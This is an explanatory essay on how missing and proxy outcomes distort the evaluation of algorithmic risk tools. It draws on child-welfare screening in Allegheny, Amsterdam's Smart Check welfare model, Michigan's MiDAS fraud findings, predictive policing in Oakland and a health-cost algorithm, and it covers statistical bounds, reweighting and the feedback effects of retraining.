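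A second safeguard is that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot influence their judgment the way a flag can when a fraud officer sees it before ruling on a claim. The score can still affect the result by determining which homes investigators enter.

The strongest part of the reply uses records from outside the system. Vaithianathan and colleagues conceded "valid concerns" that the model might be predicting how institutions respond rather than harm. So they linked the county's data to records from the children's hospital that most local children use. They compared the odds of a hospital visit for children in the high-risk category with the odds for other reported children. An odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups had the same odds, and 2 means that the high-risk group's odds were double. They included cancer as a placebo because parental neglect does not cause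 it, so a good measure of maltreatment should not predict it.

| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or attempted suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the scores contain information about harm. Hospital staff could treat these children without knowing how the county had scored them, and whether a child has a broken arm doesn't depend on an agency's judgment. The connection is clearly weaker for Black children, for whom being in the high-risk category raised the odds of an abuse injury by only 23%.

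The cancer row only partly supports the developers' conclusion that the tool picks out abuse-related risk only. They saw no strong correlation with cancer, and chance could explain the figure for all children. But among children who are not Black, the high-risk category predicted cancer about as well as it predicted injury from abuse. Cancer is rare in children, so this estimate is imprecise (anywhere from 1.16 to 2.43 is plausible). Still, something besides maltreatment may connect high scores with hospital visits, such as poor health or how often a family uses that hospital.

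A higher rate of injury also does not establish that a given flag was right. According to the county, 0.65% of children with the top score had a hospital visit for suicide or self-inflicted injury, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest, a 21-fold difference. Yet more than 99 in 100 top-scoring children had no such visit. Most neglect leaves no injury for a hospital to record, and many injuries are accidents. If the county protected some high-scoring children by intervening, the comparison would also understate the danger they had been in.

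A trial in Colorado provides a cleaner test of a similar tool. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose households had been randomly assigned to one of two groups. The software calculated scores for both groups, but the teams deciding on investigations could look them up for only one. In the group whose scores were hidden, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment. Nobody had acted on those scores, so they cannot have caused the harm they predicted. Grimon and Mills also excluded the first 30 days, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

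Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This is evidence that the tool helped, but not that teams should simply follow the score. Teams with access did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to search through family history and let them concentrate on what the caller had reported. Their estimates suggest that automatically investigating high-scoring families would have worked less well.

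Allegheny County still presents its tool as in use. At the end of October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In 2024 the county had said that the tool predicted removal by a judge, and the page mentions no change of target. If the target has not changed, the county is now describing removal, a proxy for harm, as harm itself, and a call screener could easily take that description at face value.

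### Smart Check in Amsterdam

It is easier to establish whether a welfare application is accurate. The applicant either declared a bank account or did not, and an investigation does not change that. Amsterdam relied on this when it developed Smart Check, a model for selecting which new applications its investigators should examine.

The city had no independent list of wrong applications. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. A welfare official reported that more than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates put actual fraud at around 3% of applications.

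The past investigations were also a poor sample of applicants, because someone had already found most of the people in them suspicious. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, staff had labelled more than 50% of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If half the training cases deserved investigation and the scores were accurate for that group, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.3 to 1. Now suppose that only 7% of ordinary applicants deserve investigation. The odds before looking at any details fall from 1 to 1 down to 7 to 93, so the same score should mean odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a chance of roughly 9%. A cut-off that seems to mean "more likely than not" could therefore produce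 flags that are wrong nine times in ten. This rough calculation assumes that the model's 15 variables, such as assets and earlier benefits, are equally informative in both groups.

Amsterdam then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Few agencies run such a test, and the city could use it to learn which flags were wrong. The test was imperfect because the reviewers were still judging "investigation-worthiness". If they knew that the model had flagged every application they reviewed, they may also have been inclined to agree with it.

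They still found many errors. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as people with a Western one. The developers almost eliminated the gap between nationalities by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less. In internal tests, the new model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

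The city tried this version on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the official Dutch register of algorithms, gives April to July. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than foreigners.

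Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the mismatch between 50% and 7%. A higher threshold could have fixed the number of flags, but it's not clear that it would have fixed the reversed bias. The team asked for perhaps another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city went back to relying on caseworkers. Its tests had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch citizens.

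The register now lists Smart Check as out of use. Its entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. That claim was reasonable given the tests before the pilot, but the entry does not mention that the pilot contradicted it.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS issue findings of fraud. Staff then worked on some of the cases, but MiDAS alone made most of the findings that the state later reviewed. The findings carried penalties, and some led to criminal charges.

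An analyst who examined the agency's files in 2015 could have concluded that the system was working well. Of the 67,739 findings that either stood unchallenged or went through an appeal, only 4,955 (7%) were appealed, and the analyst could naturally have treated the other 93% as confirmed.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results of the agency's review of unappealed fraud findings.

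| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan reversed about 44,000 unemployment fraud cases overall, according to Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before. An earlier review of 22,427 cases had found an error rate of 93% in those the computer decided alone (Associated Press, 2017).

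In most of the reversed cases, the agency explained, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly called it fraud, so these numbers do not mean that 85% of the people it accused had been paid correctly. In other cases, an employer had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was reporting in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, since in many of them it had never collected the penalty.

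Staff involvement seems to have helped, but 44% is still a very high error rate for findings that a person had handled. The comparison is also uncertain because the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, and the cases staff received may have been stronger. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff have made every fraud determination since August 2015 and contacted the claimant or employer when they need more information.

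The reversals are also official decisions. They are more credible than the original findings because the agency was admitting its own mistakes and paying back $20.8 million, although the new managers had political reasons to distance themselves from the agency's past. The upheld findings are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who reads the same file and reaches the same conclusion adds little evidence about what the claimant intended.

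### Recorded drug crime in Oakland

Police records omit any crime that nobody reports or discovers, and hardly anyone reports a friend's drug use. The records therefore depend heavily on where officers look. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined what would happen if a police force used such records for forecasting. They ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, on drug-crime data from Oakland, California.

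For comparison, they estimated drug use from a national health survey instead of police records. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, reports that police data placed most drug crime in a few neighbourhoods, while the health data implied that it was happening all over the city. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but police following the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Any extra crimes that officers found in the targeted neighbourhoods would then enter the data for the next forecast. Other researchers have modelled this process mathematically.

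The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions that a police force had actually received. Lum and Isaac also had to assume that people commit drug crimes where they live. A survey of drug use is a poor guide to dealing, so if the police were concentrating on street markets, their map could be more accurate for that purpose than the comparison suggests.

Critics sometimes object that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replies that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified its description. Calling the data crime reports instead of arrests makes little difference for drug offences if a report usually exists because an officer discovered the offence.

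PredPol's founders published their own study two years later, using data from Los Angeles. They found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but the comparison can't reveal a bias that both got from the same police records. Lum and Isaac needed a health survey to detect that kind of bias.

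### Medical costs as a measure of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complicated conditions, and some have used software to choose them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used program that ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Cost is a convenient measure because every insurer records it and sicker people tend to cost more. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the study to illustrate the danger of a poor proxy, noting that care for Black patients in the United States often costs considerably less than care for white patients with similar needs.

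The program predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, so comparing its predictions with later bills would have revealed little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared the number of chronic illnesses in Black and white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Choosing patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

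A count of diagnoses is also flawed, because doctors can diagnose only the patients they see. Black patients who had less access to care would probably have had more undiagnosed illness, so this error would make the gap look too small. The researchers found that Black patients were also sicker according to laboratory results and blood pressure.

### Which labels can anyone check?

Obermeyer and colleagues could measure how far cost diverged from illness because the two are recorded separately. A high bill does not change a patient's blood-sugar reading, and the laboratory has no reason to take the score into account. The Oakland comparison had the same advantage, since people answering a health survey were not reporting to the police. In both studies the second source was imperfect, but its errors had different causes from those of the first, so a large disagreement was informative.

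Amsterdam had to create its second source by paying staff to look at applications again. This worked because the application and bank statement are still available after an application is flagged. The city could have learned more by also sending its reviewers a random sample of unflagged applications, without telling them which applications had been flagged.

In Michigan's case, an agency can check for overpayment by using an employer's payroll to establish whether someone earned wages in a particular week, but payroll doesn't show whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone. A hearing can bring out new facts and may make an honest mistake obvious. For many claimants, though, the finding of fraud will remain an opinion that another official can only share or reject.

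Removal from home is even harder to check. Hospital records can show whether high-scoring children who stay with their parents are injured more often, and evidence from Pittsburgh and Colorado suggests they are. Once a court has placed a child in foster care, hospital records can't show whether that child would have been injured at home. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* favourably compares the accuracy of the second version of its tool with that of digital mammography in women without symptoms. But a surgeon can check a suspicious mammogram by taking a tissue sample, and the county has no equivalent test for a child it has already removed.

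## Statistical theory: what missing outcomes leave unknown

An agency has no outside record of what the people it detains would have done if free, so it can rely only on its own files and the assumptions it is willing to make. Statisticians have worked out how much an agency can learn from its files alone and what each common assumption adds.

The notation needs three letters. X stands for everything the system records about a person, such as age and past arrests. D is the decision, which is 1 if officials act on the flag and 0 if they leave the person alone. Y is the untreated outcome, which is 1 if the person would have the predicted outcome when left alone and 0 otherwise. Everyone has a value of Y, but the files contain it only for people with D = 0. (Papers on bail and lending often number D the other way round, so that 1 means a release or a loan.)

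### Worst-case limits

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of this problem in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method to philosophers of science. It starts by splitting the base rate into two parts:

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | D=0) × P(D=0) + P(Y=1 | D=1) × P(D=1)

The vertical bar means "among", so P(Y=1 | D=0) is the share of people left alone who have the outcome. The invented agency that detains 500 of 10,000 people knows three of the four quantities on the right. Of the 9,500 people it left free, 19 (0.2%) offended. Those left free make up 95% of the population, and those detained make up 5%. The fourth quantity, P(Y=1 | D=1), is the precision of the flags. The agency's files contain no data on it, so it could be anything between 0 and 1.

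Let k be the number of detained people who would have offended. Setting k to 0 and to 500 gives the worst-case limits.

| Measure | Formula | k = 0 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | k / 500 | 0% | 100% |
| Base rate | (19 + k) / 10,000 | 0.19% | 5.19% |
| Recall | k / (19 + k) | 0% | 96.3% |
| False-positive rate | (500 − k) / (9,981 − k) | 5.0% | 0% |

Every whole number from 0 to 500 fits the files equally well, so nobody can narrow these limits without more information or an assumption. The range for the base rate is five percentage points wide because 5% of the outcomes are missing. Manski shows that the width of the range always equals the percentage of outcomes that are missing.

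The last row is the share of harmless people whom the agency flags. Because the agency detains few people, a vendor could truthfully advertise that this rate can't exceed 5%, even if every flag were wrong.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't fill in the missing outcomes. Suppose the agency expands to a million people and all the proportions stay the same. It can now estimate the offending rate of the 950,000 people left free about ten times as precisely, but it still knows nothing about what any of the 50,000 detained people would have done. Manski separates *statistical imprecision*, which shrinks as a sample grows, from an *identification problem*, which remains even with unlimited data.

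A simulation in *Hidden Tails* estimated a range for tail risk, the average size of a model's largest errors, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people, the average width of the estimated range fell from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part of that width due to missing outcomes stayed at 0.095.

William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, and Cochran later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should report a wide range when that is all they can support, because stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusions less credible. A range of 0% to 100% won't help the agency choose a better threshold, though it does show that the agency's files don't prove its flags accurate.

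### Guessing from similar people

The most common way to get a single number is to assume that outcomes are *missing at random*. Among people with the same X, those whom officials acted on would have had the outcome just as often as those left alone:

P(Y=1 | X, D=1) = P(Y=1 | X, D=0)

Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. A judge who releases one defendant and detains another with an identical file may have noticed something in court that the file omits. If that observation predicts offending, the released defendant's behaviour is a poor guide to what the detained one would have done.

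Lenders use *reject inference* to guess how rejected applicants would have repaid. Some take the default rate among accepted customers and increase it by a rough factor. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) lists five standard methods and warns that when rejection depends on the outcome itself, the result depends entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model fits. Newer methods label rejected applicants more selectively. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) infers outcomes for only some of them, and *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* selects which to label using outlier detection and the model's confidence. These methods still don't provide actual repayment records for rejected applicants.

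These guesses can also make a model look better while it gets worse. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested several methods through repeated retraining and found that accuracy could rise while recall collapsed. This is possible because defaults are rare. If 4% of customers default, a model that predicts everyone will repay is 96% accurate but catches no defaulters.

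A more ambitious approach uses a *shadow variable*, a recorded characteristic that predicts the outcome but plays no part of its own in the decision. Suppose 60% of accepted customers who defaulted had recently moved house, compared with 20% of those who repaid. Among rejected applicants, 24% had recently moved. If the lender paid no attention to moving, about 10% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, because a group with 10% defaulters and 90% repayers would contain 24% recent movers. The lender can therefore estimate the missing default rate without assuming that rejected applicants would default as often as accepted ones.

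*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a 2013 study that Bücker co-wrote and that used this approach. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. With no assumptions about the rejected applicants, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%. The 2013 study used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, because it had almost no bearing on whether the bank accepted them.

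It barely predicted default either, scoring 0.33 on a measure of predictive strength where the conventional minimum is 10. None of the bank's 13 characteristics would have worked. The four that seemed irrelevant to acceptance scored 3.0 at most, and the only one above 10 was the credit bureau score, which was among the strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker also found no usable shadow variable in data on 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club.

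This is to be expected, because a lender trying to predict default will use whatever predicts it. Any characteristic that predicts default strongly enough to serve as a check has therefore probably already influenced the lender's decision. The same would be true of a competent system for predicting violence.

Lenders have an advantage over courts because a rejected applicant can often borrow elsewhere, while a detained defendant has no chance to offend in the community. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, followed the credit reports of both accepted and rejected applicants. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their report, and the rejected ones defaulted more often. To use those defaults as a substitute for the missing ones, researchers must assume that people who repay a credit card would also repay the loan they were refused. That is a much smaller assumption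 than the one needed to infer their outcomes from other people's.

### Weighting, and people nobody leaves alone

*Weighting* uses only the observed outcomes but counts some of them as more than one person. Suppose 100 defendants have the same recorded features and the same high score. Judges release 70 and detain 30, and 7 of the 70 offend. Each released defendant then counts as 100/70 people, or about 1.4, so the 7 offenders count as 10. In general, each person left alone gets a weight of 1 / P(D=0 | X), where P(D=0 | X) is the chance that someone with features X is left alone.

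The method still assumes that outcomes are missing at random. It also requires every kind of person to have some chance of being left alone, which is called *positivity* or *overlap*. If judges had detained all 100 defendants, the weight would be one divided by zero. Very small chances are also a problem, because one released person may have to represent a thousand. When Bücker weighted the German bank's 4,000 accepted applications, they held only as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. The figure was 154 in the model that allowed acceptance to depend on default.

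De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption for selective labels. Officials never release the defendants they find easiest to judge dangerous. Sometimes the law rules out release, as in New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

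A strict threshold breaks the condition for every flagged person. The agency detains everyone above its cut-off, so P(D=0 | X) is zero for all 500. This does remove the problem of hidden reasons, since officials who always follow the score can't be acting on anything the files omit. But it also makes the comparison that missing at random calls for impossible, because no free person shares a detained person's features.

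A model will still produce a number for the 500 by extending the pattern it found among low scorers. That's reasonable just above the cut-off, since people there probably resemble those just below it. It's less reasonable at higher scores, where the agency is most confident.

*Hidden Tails* examines 390,644 applications in Lending Club's 2012 records. The company issued no loans on the 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660. Of three models for predicting default, the one with the lowest tail risk on issued loans had the highest estimated tail risk across all applicants. The estimates for all applicants assume that patterns among borrowers also hold for people who never got a loan, so they don't establish which model is best. But they show that a lender could pick the wrong model by testing only on its customers.

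### Cases on which experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using officials' judgement in place of missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict the officials' decisions, which is possible because every case has a recorded decision. Where the model predicts less than a 5% chance that officials would let the outcome be observed, they treat the officials' judgement as the true outcome. They then use weighting to correct for the remaining selection.

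The researchers tried this method on the first hotline referral for each of 47,305 children in Allegheny County. Outcomes were missing for calls that screeners thought safe, because the county can record a removal from home only after an investigation. In the real data the method changed little, since screeners seldom agreed that firmly on dismissing a call. It helped much more in a partly artificial version of the data, where a model trained only on observed outcomes performed poorly on the confidently dismissed calls. But the researchers built that version so that confident dismissals were always correct. This shows that the method can pass on expert knowledge when experts have it, but not whether the county's screeners do.

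In their later paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues added a check on whether a predicted decision depends on the past choices of many screeners or only a few. This guards against mistaking one person's habit for a consensus, but it can't detect a mistake that all the screeners make. They suggest comparing results across demographic groups, which may warn of shared bias but can't prove it or rule it out.

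The danger is greatest with a strict threshold. The agency's officers all agree about the 500 because they detain all of them. Using the officers' judgement to fill in the missing outcomes would give 500 would-be offenders and a precision of 100%. Assuming instead that the detained people are like the people left free gives one would-be offender and a precision of 0.2%. Both methods use the same files, but their answers fall at or near opposite ends of the worst-case range.

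### Limiting the hidden differences

An analyst can assume that hidden differences are not too large, which is weaker than assuming they don't exist but stronger than assuming nothing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) does this with two multipliers, written Γ (gamma). For people with the same recorded features, the analyst sets the lowest and highest values the hidden rate could take, as multiples of the observed rate. Setting both multipliers to 1 is equivalent to assuming that outcomes are missing at random, and removing the restriction gives the worst-case limits again.

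In the example of the 100 defendants, judges released 70, and 7 of those (10%) offended. Without any assumption about the 30 detained defendants, we know only that between 7 and 37 of the 100 would offend if all were released. If we assume that the detained defendants are at least as likely to offend as the released ones, and at most twice as likely, then between 3 and 6 of the 30 would offend. The total is then between 10 and 13, a range of 3 percentage points instead of 30.

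The multiplier of 2 can't be worked out from the files. An analyst might base it on knowledge of how much judges can learn in a short hearing. An analyst without that knowledge can report how large the hidden differences would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with loan applications from an Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences, a credit score seemed more accurate for richer applicants than for poorer ones. They then calculated how large those differences would need to be for the gap to vanish, so that readers could judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

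For half of the agency's flags to be right, the detained people would have to be 250 times as likely to offend as the people left free. A sceptic will find that absurd, and a defender will answer that the score is meant to find such people. The calculation can't settle the argument, because the agency released nobody like its detainees, and so the multiplier includes how well the score predicts offending, which is the point in dispute. The judges did release some defendants with the same features as those they detained, so the multiplier in their case covers only what the files omit.

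Knowing the overall rate from an outside source can narrow the range further. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger. About half had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those had a cancer diagnosis, or 1.5% of the whole group. Without further information, the rate for the whole group could be anything from 1.5% to about 50%. The rate in national statistics is about 2%, which implies that roughly 1% of the untested women had cancer.

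The researchers built this total into a Bayesian model, which combines prior knowledge with the data to produce a range of plausible values. Without the total, the estimated risk of cancer rose and then fell with age, contrary to medical evidence. Younger women seldom have mammograms, and those who do are unusually likely to have cancer. When the researchers included the total, estimated risk rose with age. The model also predicted risk reasonably well for untested women who came back for a later visit. Cancer was 2.5 times as common in the fifth of them with the highest predicted risk as in the lowest fifth.

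The agency could calculate its precision with the same subtraction if it had a reliable count of the offences to expect without any detentions. But cancer statistics include cases from outside any one testing programme, while an agency that detains everyone it flags has only current totals that its detentions have changed.

Balachandar and colleagues used a second constraint, which they call expertise. They assume that doctors order tests mainly according to risk, and that some features, such as height, affect testing only through risk. This is sensible for mammograms, but using it to audit a detention system would mean assuming part of what the audit is supposed to find out.

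### Comparing algorithms when outcomes are missing

An agency may care less about how accurate its algorithm is than about whether another would be better, and missing outcomes can leave that unknown too. *Hidden Tails* gives an example in which outcomes are available for a quarter of a population, and half of those are positive. One model predicts a positive outcome for everybody and another predicts a negative one for everybody, so they are equally accurate on the available records. If all the missing outcomes are negative, the first model is wrong about 87.5% of people and the second about 12.5%, and if they are all positive, these figures are reversed.

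The paper's main result is a formula for the exact range of tail risks that fit the records, given a limit on hidden differences. Its version of Γ restricts the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the observed outcomes are positive and Γ is 2, between a third and two-thirds of the missing outcomes can be positive. If the limit is correct and the ranges for two models don't overlap, the model with the lower range has the lower tail risk, whatever the missing outcomes are.

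*Hidden Tails* tests what happens when the limit is wrong. It takes loans with known outcomes and hides about 55% of those outcomes in 20 different ways, with Γ equal to 3. An analyst who assumed a limit below 2 got ranges that never contained the true tail risk. An analyst who assumed no hidden differences ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct limit, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. Leaving some pairs unranked to avoid errors seems worthwhile, but the analyst could set the correct limit only by knowing how the outcomes had been hidden.

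Recovering the most informative 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty due to missing outcomes, compared with 16% for a random selection. But those outcomes existed and somebody could look them up, which is impossible for a detained person.

Some comparisons have the same result whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an algorithm could make fewer errors in each of two groups without widening the gap between their flag rates. They first assume the algorithm was right wherever the outcome is missing. No other assumption about those outcomes makes the algorithm harder to improve on. If it can still be improved, they can construct a single replacement that makes fewer errors in both groups, without widening the gap, under every possible set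 of missing outcomes.

At most 37 of the 100 defendants would have offended, even if all 30 who were detained would have. Flagging all 100 is therefore wrong at least 63 times, while flagging none is wrong at most 37 times. An auditor could recommend dropping the flag for this type of defendant without knowing whether the 30 detained defendants would have offended, as long as missing an offender counts as no worse than flagging a harmless person.

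If the test finds no room for improvement, that shows only that the existing algorithm might be efficient, because the test resolves every uncertainty in the algorithm's favor. The theorem also requires that among every kind of person, some outcomes are observed and both results occur. The judges met that condition by releasing 70 defendants despite their high scores, but the agency does not meet it because it released none of its 500.

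## Models of scores that change outcomes and learn from their own decisions

Worst-case limits and weighting assume that the untreated outcome is a fixed fact missing from the records. Using a score over time creates two more problems. Officials' actions can change what happens to people, so even complete outcome data may reveal little about whether the forecasts were right. And when an agency updates its model, it usually trains the new one on records that the old one influenced.

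### Withholding a treatment that works

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' hypothetical cancer centre, which reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, is an example of a general result that they prove for a very simple setting. The treatment and the outcome are both binary, and the model uses one binary feature, which in the cancer example is whether the tumour grows fast. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

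They measure *discrimination*, which is how well the model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't, usually with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 are alive after six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The centre trained its model when everyone got radiotherapy, so the model forecasts a 60% chance of survival for the slow group and 40% for the fast group. The centre now treats only patients with a forecast above 50%.

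| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow group | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast group | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths, both groups | 100 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model's AUC improves even though twenty more patients die. With a single yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of two shares. The share of survivors who had the good forecast rises from 60 in 100 to 60 in 80, and the share of deaths that had the poor forecast rises from 60 in 100 to 80 in 120.

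Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers any group's chances and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts. This holds however well the model predicted beforehand, so an excellent validation study does not rule out the problem. In their simulations, some models harmed patients while the AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Doctors already use forecasts this way. For instance, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment, and doctors may withdraw life support after a poor coma prognosis.

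A rising AUC can also reflect a benefit to patients. Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so the AUC rises when the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens. That can happen because the patients with the better outlook improved or because those with the worse outlook deteriorated.

| Earlier practice | New practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only good forecasts | Patients did worse | Patients did better |
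| Treat no one | Treat only good forecasts | Patients did better | Patients did worse |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Patients did better | Patients did worse |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Patients did worse | Patients did better |

The paper proposes this as a way to find out afterwards whether a model did harm, and does not recommend it for testing new models. Few hospitals would meet the conditions anyway, because most models use many features and doctors rarely treated everyone or no one before the model was introduced.

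Another common check is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a 40% forecast, 40% have the outcome. This check would have alerted the cancer centre, because the model forecast 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcome for any group. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or the change made no difference. For example, if 40% of a group survive with or without radiotherapy, the treatment has no effect on the group's survival rate.

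They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That seems too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If radiotherapy had done nothing for fast-growing tumours, stopping it would have spared 100 people the side effects without changing their survival, which is what the centre hoped for.

Retraining the model could also remove the centre's warning. The new model forecasts 20% survival for the fast group, which is still below the threshold, so the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy and 20% survive. The new model is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.71, but in every 200 patients, 20 who would have lived with treatment still die.

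### When prevention makes a good forecast look wrong

A self-defeating prediction, by contrast, prompts people to prevent the outcome it forecasts, so a sound prediction can look wrong in the records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that a patient will soon return to hospital, which leads staff to arrange extra care after discharge.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% chance of readmission if they get no extra care, and another 100 each have a 10% chance. A model predicts both risks correctly. Nurses then visit the first group at home and halve its readmissions, from 40 to 20. The model has now predicted twice as many readmissions as occurred in that group, and its AUC across all 200 patients falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

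The records would look the same if the visits had done nothing and the patients' risk had been 20% all along. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might therefore withdraw a model that was helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. The researchers would prefer to give the model to randomly selected clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it.

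Hospitals can also update a model instead of withdrawing it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes growing agreement that they should do so regularly, since patients and treatments change. It also warns that effective care for high-risk patients can invalidate a model's predictions. In the readmission example, a model trained on the latest records gives the first group a 20% risk. If the hospital visits only patients above 30%, the visits stop and readmissions return to 40%. The next model predicts 40% again, and the visits resume. The forecast alternates between 40% and 20% for as long as the hospital keeps retraining, with each model accurate on its training data but wrong about the patients it scores next.

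Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating. In one of their examples, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it and admissions fall. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes, it underestimates the drug's danger. In another example, influenza vaccination can make the disease look so mild that vaccination seems unnecessary.

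Their main theorem covers help that increases gradually with the score, without a cut-off. Suppose that for every ten points of predicted risk, nurses lower the real risk by five points. A patient whose untreated risk is 40% gets a first forecast of 40%, and the help cuts the risk to 20%. The retrained model forecasts 20%, so the nurses do half as much and the risk is 30%. Further retraining gives risks of 25%, then 27.5%, and the forecast settles near 27%.

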